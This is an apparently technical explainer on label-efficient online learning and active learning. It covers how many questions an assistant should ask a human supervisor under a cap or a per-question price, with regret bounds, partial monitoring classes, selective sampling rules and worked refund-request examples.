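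Cui and colleagues calculate asking schedules for random inputs under a fixed budget. They also assume that a perfect rule exists, here a straight boundary between two classes, but their learner adjusts its own boundary instead of choosing a rule from a list. It aims to be as accurate as possible at the end of the run, so mistakes along the way don't matter. In their best schedule, the learner asks about cases at an intermediate distance from its boundary, because it rarely misclassifies distant cases, and very close ones change the classifier too little to be worth a question.

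In an example where the learner may ask about 40% of cases, this range narrows throughout the run. A learner that chooses its questions for the largest immediate improvement starts with a much wider range and runs out of questions early.

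## Charging for each question instead of capping the number

The rules so far assume a fixed number of questions. A designer can instead give the agent a penalty c for each question and let it choose how many to ask. With c = 1, a question counts as much as an error. If the agent makes 1,400 errors and asks 300 questions, and its best policy would have made 1,000 errors, its regret is 1,400 + 300 − 1,000 = 700.

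The best policy is not charged for questions in this sum. Zolghadr, Bartók and colleagues justify this in *Online Learning with Costly Features and Labels* by pointing out that a fixed predictor has no use for labels. Charging the predictor for every label would also lower the agent's regret by cT, so even an agent that asked in every round would seem to do well.

### How many questions to buy

An agent that asks at random moments has a regret bound of T√(2 ln N / B), not counting what it pays for its B questions. With the price included, the total is:

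Total = T√(2 ln N / B) + cB

More questions lower the first term and raise the second. The total is smallest when one more question would lower the first term by exactly c:

T√(2 ln N) / (2B^(3/2)) = c

Solving for B gives the best number of questions:

B = (T² ln N / (2c²))^(1/3)

For the assistant with c = 1, the best B is about 486 questions. The bound on extra errors is about 973, and the total is about 1,460. At the best B, the bound on extra errors is always twice the charge for questions, cB, so the total is 3cB, or 3(cT² ln N / 2)^(1/3), which grows in proportion to T^(2/3).

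| Price | Questions | Bound on extra errors | Paid for questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,258 | 452 | 226 | 677 |
| 1 | 486 | 973 | 486 | 1,460 |
| 10 | 105 | 2,096 | 1,048 | 3,144 |
| 100 | 23 | 4,516 | 2,258 | 6,774 |

The number of questions also grows in proportion to T^(2/3), so an agent with a longer run asks on a smaller share of requests. At c = 1, the assistant asks on about 4.9% of requests in a run of 10,000 but 0.49% in a run of 10 million.

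When the price per question is below about 0.011, the formula gives more questions than there are requests, so the assistant should ask every time. When the price is above about 320, the total exceeds 10,000, and the bound gives no reason to ask. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018) describes the same two extremes for agents that pay to see their rewards, and says the difficult decisions lie between them.

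### When the price is wrong

Suppose a question really costs as much as one error, but the designer sets a different price. The assistant then buys the wrong number of questions:

| Price used | Questions | Total at the true price of 1 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,258 | 2,710 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 772 | 1,544 | 6% |
| 1 | 486 | 1,460 | – |
| 2 | 306 | 1,532 | 5% |
| 10 | 105 | 2,201 | 51% |

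A rough estimate of the price is good enough, since being off by a factor of two hardly matters. An estimate that is off by a factor of ten does a lot of damage, especially if it is too low. At a tenth of the true price, the assistant makes about 520 fewer errors but asks about 1,770 more questions.

### Asking as a move in a game

A better rule than asking at random might avoid the T^(2/3) growth. Partial monitoring, the theory of incomplete feedback, shows when that growth is unavoidable.

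Two tables define a partial monitoring game. The loss matrix gives the loss for each combination of action and outcome, and the feedback matrix gives what the agent sees. The agent knows both tables in advance, but during the game it sees only the feedback, not the outcome or its own loss. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, use the example of a spam filter that can answer "don't know" at a price. For the assistant, the same game looks like this:

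| Action | Loss if a refund is due | Loss if it isn't | Feedback if due | Feedback if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 0 | 1 | nothing | nothing |
| Refuse | 1 | 0 | nothing | nothing |
| Ask | c | c | "due" | "not due" |

In this version, the supervisor settles any request the assistant asks about, so asking adds c to the assistant's loss but can't lead to an error. Regret is the assistant's total loss minus the loss from always taking the best single action, which may be to ask.

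Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that every game with finitely many actions and outcomes belongs to one of four classes. The names of the classes come from *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011), which covered most games with two outcomes. The refund game can fall into any of them:

| Class | Lowest achievable regret | Refund game |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | Asking is free |
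| Easy | About √T | c is above 0 and at most 1/2 |
| Hard | About T^(2/3) | c is above 1/2 |
| Hopeless | Proportional to T | The assistant can't ask |

For easy games, the theorem left open a logarithmic factor, which *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019) removed.

### Global and local observability

To find the best action, an agent needs to know only the differences between the actions' losses, not the losses themselves. The loss from refunding is 1 lower than the loss from refusing if a refund is due and 1 higher if it isn't, so every answer from the supervisor reveals the difference. A game is globally observable if the agent can estimate all such differences by combining the feedback from all its actions. If the assistant couldn't ask the supervisor, it would learn nothing about the difference, and the game would be hopeless.

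Local observability is a stricter condition. Two actions are neighbours if the best choice can switch directly from one to the other as the mix of outcomes changes. A game is locally observable if the agent can compare any two neighbours using only feedback from those two, or from other actions that are just as good when the two are tied. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) proves matching rates for games with linear losses. It explains that under this condition the agent can learn efficiently, from actions that perform at least as well as the ones it is comparing.

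Suppose the charge for asking is 0.2. The best action is to refuse if refunds are due on fewer than 20% of requests, to refund if they are due on more than 80%, and to ask in between. Refusing and refunding are therefore both neighbours of asking, but not of each other. Since asking reveals the outcome, the game is easy.

If asking costs more than 0.5, it is never the best action, because always taking whichever of the other two actions is right more often costs at most 0.5 per request on average. Refusing and refunding are then neighbours, and neither reveals anything. The game is hard because the assistant can compare them only by asking, which it already knows is inferior. If asking costs exactly 0.5, it ties with the other two actions when refunds are due on half the requests, and this is enough to keep the game easy.

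In label-efficient prediction, the agent acts before it hears the answer, and asking adds c to any loss from error. Asking is therefore never the best action when c is above zero, so the game is always hard.

### Why a costly answer leads to T^(2/3)

A rough calculation explains the two rates. If one policy's error rate is lower than another's by a small amount ε, the agent needs about 1/ε² answers to tell which is better. In a hard game, those answers cost about c/ε². Following the wrong policy for the whole run costs εT. The worst ε for the agent makes the two costs equal:

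c/ε² = εT, so ε = (c/T)^(1/3), and each cost is c^(1/3) T^(2/3)

With c = 1 and 10,000 requests, ε is about 4.6 percentage points and each cost is about 464 errors.

In an easy game, the action that reveals the outcome is almost as good as the alternative whenever the choice is close. Taking it to get an answer loses only about ε, so getting 1/ε² answers loses about 1/ε. Setting this equal to εT gives ε = 1/√T and a loss of √T, or about 100 errors. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) explains in similar terms why an agent that pays to see its rewards faces a harder problem than one that sees them for free.

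The jump at c = 1/2 matters only in long runs. At a price of 0.51, asking is 0.01 worse than guessing when half the requests are due a refund. Over 10,000 requests, the same calculation gives about 100 errors, as in an easy game.

Misjudging the price can be more harmful when asking settles the request. Suppose the designer sets c at 0.4, but the true price is 0.6. If refunds are due on half the requests, the assistant will eventually ask almost every time and lose 0.1 more per request than it would by guessing. This extra loss grows in proportion to T and reaches about 1,000 over 10,000 requests.

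### Apple tasting

Sometimes an ordinary action reveals the correct label. In the apple tasting model, the learner makes yes-or-no predictions and sees the correct label only when it predicts yes. The name comes from having to bite into an apple to find out whether it is good. *Apple Tasting* (2023) studies which classes of rules can be learned in this model.

The assistant faces this problem if customers always complain when it wrongly refuses them a refund but never when it wrongly grants one. Refusing then reveals the right answer, since silence means the refusal was correct. Refunding reveals nothing. The two actions are neighbours, and the feedback from refusing is enough to compare them, so the game is easy even though the assistant has no separate way to ask.

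Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs*, show that regret stays of order √T even if the agent pays 1 each time it changes its action. Their method works as follows for the assistant:

1. Refund by default.
2. On each request, start a trial of refusing with probability κ.
3. Continue the trial as long as refusing has caused fewer errors since the trial began than refunding would have.
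4. Otherwise, go back to refunding.

A trial that ends has caused at most one more error than refunding would have, plus two changes of action, however long it lasted. With κ at 1%, the assistant starts at most about 100 trials in 10,000 requests, which add up to about 300 extra errors and changes of action. If refusing is better overall, some trial will last through the last request, and the assistant misses on average at most 100 chances to start it. The chance of starting a trial is constant, but the answers determine how long it lasts.

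The same paper shows that with more than two actions and a penalty for changing between them, the agent can keep regret near √T only if, for every pair of actions, taking one of them reveals the losses of both.

Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, study a learner that also chooses the order of the cases, as an employer with a stack of applications can choose whom to interview next. They assume that some rule in a known class is perfect. When an adversary sets the order, the number of mistakes over n cases is constant, about √n or proportional to n, depending on the class of rules. When the learner chooses the order, the number of mistakes can also grow without bound but no faster than log n.

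### Paying for a better answer

A price per question doesn't always make the game hard. In *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation*, Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues (2026) consider a service that can answer a prompt with a cheap, weak language model or pay 1 to use a strong one. They treat the strong model's answer as correct. Serving the weak answer reveals nothing, while using the strong model also shows whether the weak one was right. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 2.5, the strong model is the better choice whenever the weak model's chance of error is above 40%. Because paying is sometimes the best action, this is another case of apple tasting, which is an easy game.

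Their algorithm estimates the loss of each action from features of the prompt and the weak model's uncertainty. It usually takes the action with the lowest estimate, but tries each of the others with probability 1/(k + κ × gap), where k is the number of actions, κ is a constant and the gap is the difference between that action's estimated loss and the lowest. With two actions and κ = 100, it tries the other action 8% of the time if the gap is 0.1 and 2% of the time if the gap is 0.5. It therefore experiments mostly on close decisions. For hard games, they use a different algorithm, which experiments at a fixed rate regardless of the gap.

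Balagopalan and colleagues tested the algorithm for easy games on 12,648 questions from the BoolQ benchmark, with error costs between 1.8 and 3.3. It had a lower average total cost than CBPSide, an earlier method based on confidence intervals. A method that explores first and then commits to what it has learned was also competitive, although its regret grows as T^(2/3). They attribute this to the run being short for prompts with 138 features each. They tuned every method in hindsight, which a deployed system couldn't do.

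### Paying to see rewards, and when to stop

In the problems so far, one answer is enough to score every policy. When rewards are separate, the agent may have to pay to see each one. *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations* (Seldin and colleagues, 2014) introduced this problem, called bandits with paid observations. In each round, the agent chooses one of N actions and can pay c for each reward it wants to see, including those of actions it didn't take. Over T rounds, the main term of the paper's regret bound is (cN ln N)^(1/3) T^(2/3), and no algorithm can improve on this in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors. The N outside the logarithm is there because the agent has to pay for each action's reward separately, and with 10 actions it roughly doubles the bound.

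Krueger and colleagues study an agent whose rewards come from fixed distributions and who sees the reward of an action only if it pays. They argue that the best strategy is to pay for a while and then stop for good. If the agent isn't willing to pay in one round, it learns nothing before the next and has fewer rounds left in which to use an answer, so the answer can only be worth less.

Charging for each question removes one reason to ask late in a run. Under a cap, a question left over at the end is wasted, so the agent might as well ask it. If each question instead carries a charge of c, the agent saves c by not asking, so the benefit of a question must exceed c even at the end of the run.

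Deciding when to stop asking is difficult because a single answer rarely changes which action looks best. An agent that considers only the next answer may judge it worthless and stop too soon. For K actions with yes-or-no rewards and T rounds, an exact calculation would have to cover on the order of T^(2K) states, or 10^16 for two actions and 10,000 rounds.

Krueger and colleagues instead propose a heuristic. The agent estimates how many more answers it would need to change its mind, multiplies that number by c, and asks only if the result is less than the regret it expects from committing now, scaled by a tunable factor. Suppose the assistant has checked two policies 49 times each, their success rates differ by 10 percentage points, and it estimates that it would need 50 more answers to change its mind. Let c = 1, the factor be 1, and the expected regret be 0.01 per request. With 10,000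 requests left, the total expected regret is 100, which is more than 50, so the assistant continues asking. With 4,000 left, it stops because the total is only 40.

In simulations with 10,000 rounds and prices of 2 and 50, this heuristic never quite beat the best alternative, but it was more reliable across prices. Methods that ignored the price sometimes did poorly.

Giving up questions for good is dangerous if an adversary can change which action is best. *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini, 2025) protects against this while keeping questions rare when losses come from a fixed distribution. It builds on *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning* (2024), which did the same for problems where the situation doesn't vary. Over T rounds, one of the 2025 paper's algorithms has regret of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors,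 when losses are adversarial, and of order log T when losses come from a fixed distribution and one action is clearly best in each situation. Going from 10,000 rounds to a million multiplies T^(2/3) by about 22 but increases log T by only half. The guarantees assume that the agent knows how often each situation occurs.

### The price hidden in a cap

The main argument for a cap is that a question and an error may have no common unit. Efroni and colleagues give the example of users annoyed by repeated requests for feedback, and that annoyance is hard to express as a number of errors. A cap can also match how people are employed. Krueger and colleagues note that keeping a human available to answer without delay is itself costly. A constant price per question is a poor description of a supervisor who is on duty all day anyway, because an extra question adds little expense until the day is full,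 and then the assistant can't ask any more.

The reply is that every cap implies a price. A designer who chooses B questions has decided that the next one isn't worth buying, and the condition for the best B gives the price at which that would be right:

c = T√(2 ln N) / (2B^(3/2))

For the assistant, a cap of 500 implies a charge of about 0.96 errors per question, compared with about 30 for a cap of 50 and about 0.12 for a cap of 2,000. The designer can check whether such a figure is reasonable by converting it to money. If a wrong decision costs $40 on average, a cap of 500 implies a charge of about $38 per question. A supervisor who earns $60 an hour and takes two minutes to answer costs only $2 per question, or 0.05 errors, and with that charge the formula gives about 3,600 questions. The designer should then raise the cap, unless interruptions do more harm than the lost time suggests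 or the supervisor has no more time.

The formula for the implied price uses a worst-case guarantee, so the price may be inaccurate in easier cases. If one policy is clearly better than the rest, the assistant may have identified it long before its 500th question. Another answer would then prevent far less than 0.96 errors, and a much smaller cap could be reasonable even at $2 a question.

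## Asking when the predictors disagree

A cap on questions, or a penalty for each one, determines how many an agent asks. The agent must still choose which rounds to ask about, and active learning studies this choice. Its main idea is that an agent learns little from an answer that every plausible rule already predicts, so it should ask where the rules disagree.

### Ten questions instead of hundreds

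Suppose 1,000 refund requests are sorted by amount, and the supervisor approves every request up to some cut-off and refuses the rest. To find the cut-off, the assistant can ask about the request in the middle, discard the half that the answer settles, and repeat. There are 1,001 possible cut-offs and each answer rules out about half of them, so 10 questions are enough.

Most random questions ask about requests whose answer the assistant could already work out. After 100 random questions, about 18 requests around the cut-off are still undecided. A binary search narrows the range that much in six questions. To find the exact cut-off, the assistant has to ask about the two requests on either side of it, which takes 667 random questions on average.

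An agent that handles requests as they arrive can't jump to the middle one, but it can choose which ones to ask about, which is called selective sampling. The simplest method, CAL (after Cohn, Atlas and Ladner), asks whenever the rules that fit all the answers so far disagree about the new request. If the 1,000 requests arrive in random order and the cut-off is in the middle, CAL asks about 14 questions, roughly half of them in the first 30 requests. It asks less often over time because fewer requests fall in the range where the rules still disagree.

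### The 4x(1 − x) rule

CAL permanently discards any rule that contradicts an answer, so it needs a perfect rule and noiseless answers. To avoid both requirements, Castro and colleagues looked for the lowest probability of asking that still preserves the worst-case guarantee of an agent that sees every label.

The method is easiest to follow when one of the N experts is perfect. An agent that sees every label and follows the majority then makes at most log₂ N mistakes. Suppose a share x of the remaining experts is in the minority, and the minority turns out to be right. If the agent asked for the label, it discards the majority, and the bound on its future mistakes falls by log₂(1/x). To offset the mistake on average, the agent must ask with probability at least 1/log₂(1/x). That is 100% on an even split, 50% if a quarter of the experts dissent and 30% if one in 10 does.

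Without a perfect expert, the agent uses Hedge, and each round goes as follows:

1. Add up the weights of the experts that say "yes", and let x be their share of the total.
2. Predict "yes" with probability x.
3. Ask with probability q = 4x(1 − x) + η/3, or 100% if that is lower, where η is the learning rate.
4. If the label arrives, divide each expert's loss by q before updating its weight.

The formula comes from slack in Hedge's regret bound, which allows each round to add η/8 however the experts vote. When the agent asks with probability q, the round actually adds about ηx(1 − x)/(2q). Setting this equal to η/8 gives q = 4x(1 − x), which is 1 on an even split and smaller on any other, so the agent can ask less often when the split is uneven. The extra η/3 covers the approximation error.

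With the assistant's learning rate of about 0.043, the chances of asking are:

| Weight behind the less popular answer | Chance of asking |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 30% | 85% |
| 20% | 65% |
| 10% | 37% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 1% | 5.4% |
| 0% | 1.4% |

The regret bound is still 107 errors, the same as when Hedge receives every label. With a fixed 5% chance of asking, the bound is 960.

The number of questions depends on how quickly one expert pulls ahead. Suppose the best expert's expected loss is lower than every other expert's by at least Δ in every round. Castro and colleagues prove that the expected number of questions is then at most:

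50/(ηΔ²) × ln(N ln T / η) + 3ηT + 1

The first term covers the period before the best expert has most of the weight, when the agent asks often, and the second covers the occasional questions after that. With the learning rate that minimizes the regret bound, the total is of order √T/Δ², up to logarithmic factors. A similar bound holds if the best expert does badly at first and outperforms the others only later.

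The constants are too large for the bound to be of much use in short runs. For 10 policies and a Δ of 10 percentage points, the bound exceeds the number of rounds until T reaches about 250 million. It shows how the number of questions grows, but how many the agent asks in practice has to be measured in experiments.

### Simulations with a noisy cut-off

Castro and colleagues tested the rule on a noisy version of the cut-off problem. Each of 50,000 cases was a random number between 0 and 1, and the true cut-off was 0.5. A case at distance d from the cut-off had the expected label with probability 1/2 + d^(κ−1)/2, so labels near the cut-off were almost random. The experts were 225 evenly spaced cut-offs, one of which was correct. They averaged the results over 500 runs at each of two noise levels, κ = 2 and κ = 1.5.

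Even the correct cut-off errs on 37.5% of cases when κ is 2 and on about 26% when κ is 1.5. The selective agent's regret was only slightly higher than that of an agent that saw every label, and both were far below the worst-case bound of about 368 errors. The selective agent asked on a small fraction of rounds, and less often when κ was 1.5 than when it was 2.

The best possible methods reduce excess error in proportion to m^(−κ/(2κ−1)) with m random labels, and to m^(−κ/(2κ−2)) if they choose which cases to label. A tenfold reduction therefore takes about 32 times as many random labels or 10 times as many chosen ones when κ is 2, and about 22 or 5 times as many when κ is 1.5. As labels accumulated, the selective agent's regret per round fell at the faster rate, although the agent did not know κ and had to take cases in the order they arrived.

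No theorem yet explains this. The bound with Δ is useless here, because the correct cut-off is better than its neighbours by only about 0.00001 per round when κ is 2. But neighbouring cut-offs disagree on fewer than 0.5% of cases, so an agent that can't tell them apart rarely has a reason to ask and loses little by following the wrong one. The simulations also suited the method, since the cases came from a fixed distribution and the best possible rule was among the experts.

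### Small margins

A single classifier can use its own uncertainty in place of disagreement between experts. A linear classifier multiplies each feature of a case by a weight and adds up the results. The sign of the sum is its prediction, and the size of the sum, the margin, measures how far the case lies from the decision boundary. Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Zaniboni (2006), in *Worst-Case Analysis of Selective Sampling for Linear Classification*, ask with this probability:

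p = b / (b + |margin|)

With b at 0.5, the agent always asks when the margin is zero, asks half the time at a margin of 0.5, and asks 10% of the time at a margin of 4.5.

They applied the rule to the Perceptron, a classic algorithm that adjusts its weights only after a mistake. With a suitable b, the selective version has the same bound on expected mistakes as the version that sees every label. This is because a large-margin mistake moves the classifier further towards a good one than a small-margin mistake does. The agent therefore learns more from each confident mistake it sees, which makes up for seeing fewer of them. The guarantee holds for any sequence that doesn't depend on the agent's current coin flip.

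Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues tested three versions on 40,000 Reuters news stories, with a separate yes-or-no task for each of the 50 most common topics. They tuned all three to the same F-measure, 0.65, which combines the share of flagged stories that are on the topic with the share of stories on the topic that are flagged. The basic version needed about 60% of the labels. A "second-order" Perceptron, which also accounts for how the features vary together, needed about 9%, and they had no clear explanation for the difference.

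The third version sets b automatically and raises it after each observed mistake, on the reasoning that a problem with many mistakes needs more labels. It therefore asks more readily as mistakes accumulate. It needed about 74% of the labels, and that share grew during the run.

Comparing methods at equal label rates matters most under a fixed budget. At equal rates between 29% and 72%, choosing questions by margin gave better accuracy than asking at random moments, and the advantage was largest at the lowest rates.

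### Why these rules don't keep to a budget

Neither method lets the designer choose the number of questions. If 20% of the weight opposes the rest on every request, the assistant asks 65% of the time under the 4x(1 − x) rule. That would be about 6,500 questions in 10,000 requests, and the assistant would use up a hard cap of 500 around request 764. The worst-case lower bound rules out a guarantee as strong as Hedge's under a small cap.

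The margin rule lacks even an upper limit on its expected number of questions. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues call this perhaps the most important gap in their work. The number of questions depends on the margins, which are not guaranteed to grow.

### How noise reduces the savings

One wrong answer can ruin a binary search. Suppose the true cut-off is at request 300, but the supervisor mistakenly approves request 500 when the search starts there. The assistant then asks only about later requests, hears "refuse" every time, and concludes that the cut-off is at 500. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, at least one of the 10 answers is wrong in about 65% of searches. Asking about five nearly identical requests at each step and taking the majority answer lowers this to about 8%, provided the errors are independent, but takes 50 questions instead of 10.

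Noise that is worst near the boundary does more damage, because that is where the agent most wants to ask. In Cavallanti, Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile (2011), *Learning noisy linear classifiers via adaptive and selective sampling*, an exponent α describes how rare such cases are: the share of cases whose chance of "yes" is within ε of 50% is at most of order ε^α. A higher α means fewer near coin flips. The paper compares how fast the excess error falls with the number of labels, m:

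| α | Selective sampling | Asking every time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | m^(−0.54) | m^(−0.60) |
| 1 | m^(−0.75) | m^(−0.67) |
| 2 | m^(−1.20) | m^(−0.75) |

Selective sampling has the faster rate only when α is above about 0.73. If no case is close to a coin flip, the number of questions grows only logarithmically with the number of cases. These rates are guarantees for particular algorithms, so a better method might also help at low values of α.

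A more general result depends on ν, the error rate of the best available rule. To come within ε of that rate, a learner given labels for randomly chosen cases needs on the order of ν/ε² labels. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) cites a bound of ν²/ε² + log(1/ε) for active learning. If the best rule errs on 10% of cases and ε is 1%, the first expression is 1,000 and the second is about 105. If the best rule makes no errors, the second expression reduces to log(1/ε). Both expressions omit constants and a factor for the complexity of the rules.

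The active bound also contains the disagreement coefficient, a factor that is large when nearly optimal rules disagree on many cases and can cancel the savings. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) removed this factor from the leading term. For small ε, every class of rules therefore benefits from active learning, but with noise the number of labels falls only by a factor proportional to ν.

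*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* shows that noise strongly affects how many expert queries an agent needs to learn which of several experts should handle each case. Standard methods query every expert in every round. Without noise, the paper's algorithm needs on the order of √T queries over T rounds, up to logarithmic factors, and a sharper analysis reduces this to a number that grows only logarithmically with T.

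An agent can also waste its questions on noise. If supervisors would approve a certain kind of refund half the time, the assistant stays uncertain about it however often it asks. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) proposes letting the agent abstain on such cases, with a penalty slightly below that of a random guess. The number of labels its algorithm needs then grows only as a power of log(1/ε), and the algorithm abstains only when the true label is nearly random. Abstaining helps only if someone else can handle the declined cases.

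### A threshold that adjusts to the budget

An agent with a budget can move its threshold according to how much it has asked recently. Zliobaite, Bifet and colleagues (2014), in *Active learning with drifting streaming data*, developed this method for streams in which the correct answers change over time. The agent asks when its confidence in its prediction is below a level θ, and then adjusts θ by a small step s:

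- After a question, θ becomes θ × (1 − s).
- After a round without a question, θ becomes θ × (1 + s).

A lower θ means that the agent must be less confident before it asks, so the asking threshold tightens after each question and loosens after each round without one. With θ starting at 0.900 and s at 0.01, a short run might look like this:

| Round | Confidence | θ before | Ask? | θ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
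| 1 | 0.950 | 0.900 | No | 0.909 |
| 2 | 0.905 | 0.909 | Yes | 0.900 |
| 3 | 0.905 | 0.900 | No | 0.909 |
| 4 | 0.700 | 0.909 | Yes | 0.900 |
| 5 | 0.600 | 0.900 | Yes | 0.891 |
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.891 | No | 0.900 |

The requests in rounds 2 and 3 are equally uncertain, but the assistant asks only about the one in round 2. If its confidence then rose to 0.99 on every request, θ would rise to match within about 10 rounds and the assistant would start asking again. If θ were fixed at 0.900, it would never ask again.

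These steps alone don't keep the agent within its budget. Since they are the same size in both directions, θ settles where the agent asks about half the time, so a separate check on how often it has asked recently has to block further questions. scikit-activeml's *VariableUncertaintyBudgetManager*, a current implementation, estimates the share of questions over roughly the last 100 rounds and allows a new one only if that share is below the budget. With a budget of 5%, the agent then pauses for about 17 rounds after each question.

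This makes the method less selective than it seems. With a 5% budget, the agent mostly waits for the pause to end and then asks about the first request in the more uncertain half. Making the loosening step 19 times smaller than the tightening step would correct this, because θ would then settle where only 5% of requests qualify. A designer could also set θ directly to the 5th percentile of confidence among recent requests.

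The method doesn't strictly cap the number of questions either. An agent that asks as soon as each pause ends will ask about once every 18 rounds, or about 556 times in 10,000 requests. The assistant would need a separate counter to stop at 500. The method also doesn't track how many rounds are left, so it can't loosen the threshold near the end to use up leftover questions. Efroni and colleagues instead match the agent's confidence intervals to its remaining budget.

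### When a confident agent is wrong

An agent that asks only when it is uncertain can't correct its confident mistakes. Suppose the company starts accepting returns of opened software, which it had always refused. The assistant is sure it should refuse these requests, so it never asks about them and never learns of the change. Zliobaite and colleagues point out that uncertain cases cluster around the decision boundary, so an agent that asks only about these cases misses changes elsewhere.

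The usual remedy is to ask some questions at random. One version of the method reserves a share for this, 10% by default in scikit-activeml, and the moving threshold decides the rest. Another strategy multiplies θ by a random number in each round, so the agent sometimes asks about a request it is fairly sure of.

Random questions find errors slowly. If the assistant reserves 50 of its 500 questions for random checks, each request has a 0.5% chance of being checked. The assistant then makes about 200 errors of a new kind before it checks one, however common those errors are. Asking all 500 questions at random would lower this to about 20 errors, but leave no questions for the uncertain cases. Under the 4x(1 − x) rule, the assistant still asks 1.4% of the time when all the experts agree, so it would make about 70 such errors before checking one. The human's answer helps the assistant choose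 a better policy only if some of its policies handle the new case correctly.

In *Dynamic budget allocation for sparsely labeled drifting data streams*, Aguiar and Cano (2024) argue that a constant labelling budget is a limitation when data drift. Their method adjusts the budget when it detects a change. An agent with a hard cap on questions can ask more after a change only if it has held some back.

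### Spending the first part of a label budget

An agent is also unreliable at the start, when it has too few labels to identify the gaps in its knowledge. Recent work on fixed label budgets examines how many labels should go to other kinds of questions first. In most of this work, the learner can choose from a pool of unlabelled cases in any order.

In noiseless problems, disagreement can guide the questions from the start, even with a hard cap. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) runs CAL with a pool size and a label cap fixed before the learner sees any data. In the problems it studies, reaching an error rate of ε takes about ε^(−(n−2)/n) labels, where n reflects the complexity of the rules, and no method with a pool size fixed in advance can improve on that exponent. Leaving out constants and logarithms, an error rate of 1% takes 10 labels for n = 4 and 40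 for n = 10, compared with 100 if the examples are chosen at random, so the learner gains less from choosing its questions as the rules get more complex.

With neural networks, uncertainty is a poor guide at first. Machnio, Nielsen and Ghazi (2026), in *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning*, compared ways of choosing which images to label in several collections. On CIFAR-100, which has small pictures in 100 categories, the best method up to about 5,000 labels picked typical images from each dense region of the data, and was about 2 percentage points more accurate than the alternatives. From about 5,000 to 25,000 labels, methods that spread the labels widely did best. Asking about the most uncertain images became worthwhile only after that.

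They explain the order by what limits accuracy at each stage. At first, the labelled images don't represent the whole collection, and the model's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. Later, the remaining errors are mostly near the boundaries between categories, where the model's uncertainty helps identify which images are worth asking about. The number of labels at which the later stage begins depends on the data and the model, so a designer can't reuse the figure of 5,000 for another task.

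Cui and Lu (2026), in *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning*, calculate how to divide a labeling budget between two stages. The learner trains a first classifier on one batch of labels, uses it to find cases near the decision boundary, and requests labels for those cases with the rest of the budget. The learner then trains the final classifier on both batches. Many earlier analyses had not counted the first classifier's labels against the budget.

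If the first batch is too small, the first classifier misjudges which cases are near the boundary. If the batch is too large, few labels are left for the cases the classifier identifies. A split somewhere in between gives the lowest error. Cui and Lu found the same trade-off when they applied the method to diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays. They also found that the error can fall, rise and fall again as the first batch grows, so a designer who increases the batch size step by step may stop too early.

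A good starting model reduces the need for that first stage. Machnio and colleagues found that models pretrained on unlabelled images needed fewer labels to get through the early stages. An assistant that starts from a pretrained model may therefore be able to rely on its own uncertainty sooner than one trained from scratch.

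## Asking as early as possible, and matching uncertainty to the budget

An agent that asks in order to learn has a reason to ask early, because an earlier answer can improve more decisions. Efroni and colleagues show that asking early works well when situations and rewards come from fixed distributions. However, an adversary can exploit an agent that asks only at the start.

They study bandit problems, in which an answer reveals only how well the chosen action did. The supervisor rates only the reply the assistant sent, not those its other nine policies would have produced, so the assistant has to try a policy to test it. Regret here is the reward lost compared with always taking the best action, and each error loses a reward of 1.

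### Moving the questions to the front

Suppose that every round presents the same situation, each action's rewards always come from the same distribution, and the agent learns only from its questions. Efroni and colleagues prove that the agent then gains nothing by waiting to ask. It can convert any strategy that asks at most B questions into one that asks in each of the first B rounds, with the same expected regret.

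The proof reorders the assistant's actions. Suppose the assistant asks about one policy in round 1, follows a second policy without asking in rounds 2 to 40, and tries a third policy and asks about it in round 41. It receives no information between the two questions, so its actions in rounds 2 to 41 are settled after round 1. It can therefore try the third policy and ask about it in round 2, then follow the second policy in rounds 3 to 41. It takes the same actions in a different order, so its expected total reward is the same. Repeating this step moves every question to the front.

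The converted strategy gets the second answer in round 2 but doesn't use it until round 42. An agent that uses each answer immediately may do better. Krueger and colleagues similarly concluded that an agent penalized for each question should ask for a while and then stop.

### The greedy reduction

When situations vary but still come from one fixed distribution, the agent can use what Efroni and colleagues call a greedy reduction. It turns any standard bandit algorithm into one that respects a budget:

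1. If a question is available, act as the algorithm recommends, ask, and give the algorithm the answer.
2. If no question is available, pick one of the earlier rounds with a question at random. Handle the new request as the algorithm would have handled it with what it knew in that round.

Suppose the algorithm makes 50 more errors than the best policy over the first 500 requests, or 0.1 extra errors per request. Later requests come from the same distribution, so a version of the algorithm chosen at random from those 500 requests also makes 0.1 extra errors per request on average. Over the remaining 9,500 requests, that adds 950 extra errors, for a total of 1,000. The latest version would usually do better than a random one, but a regret bound limits only the total extra errors over the first 500 requests, not those of any single version.

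If the original algorithm has regret of at most α√T, the greedy version has regret of about αT/√B when all B questions are available at the start. This matches the best achievable order for ordinary bandits and for the linear bandits described below.

### How greedy asking fails

Greedy asking can fail badly when an adversary controls either the situations the agent faces or when it gets new questions to ask. Efroni and colleagues give an example with two kinds of request, say refunds and delivery complaints, and two possible actions for each. In every round, the agent gets one more question to ask with probability 1/2. The adversary sends a refund request in the rounds when the agent gets a question and a delivery complaint in all other rounds.

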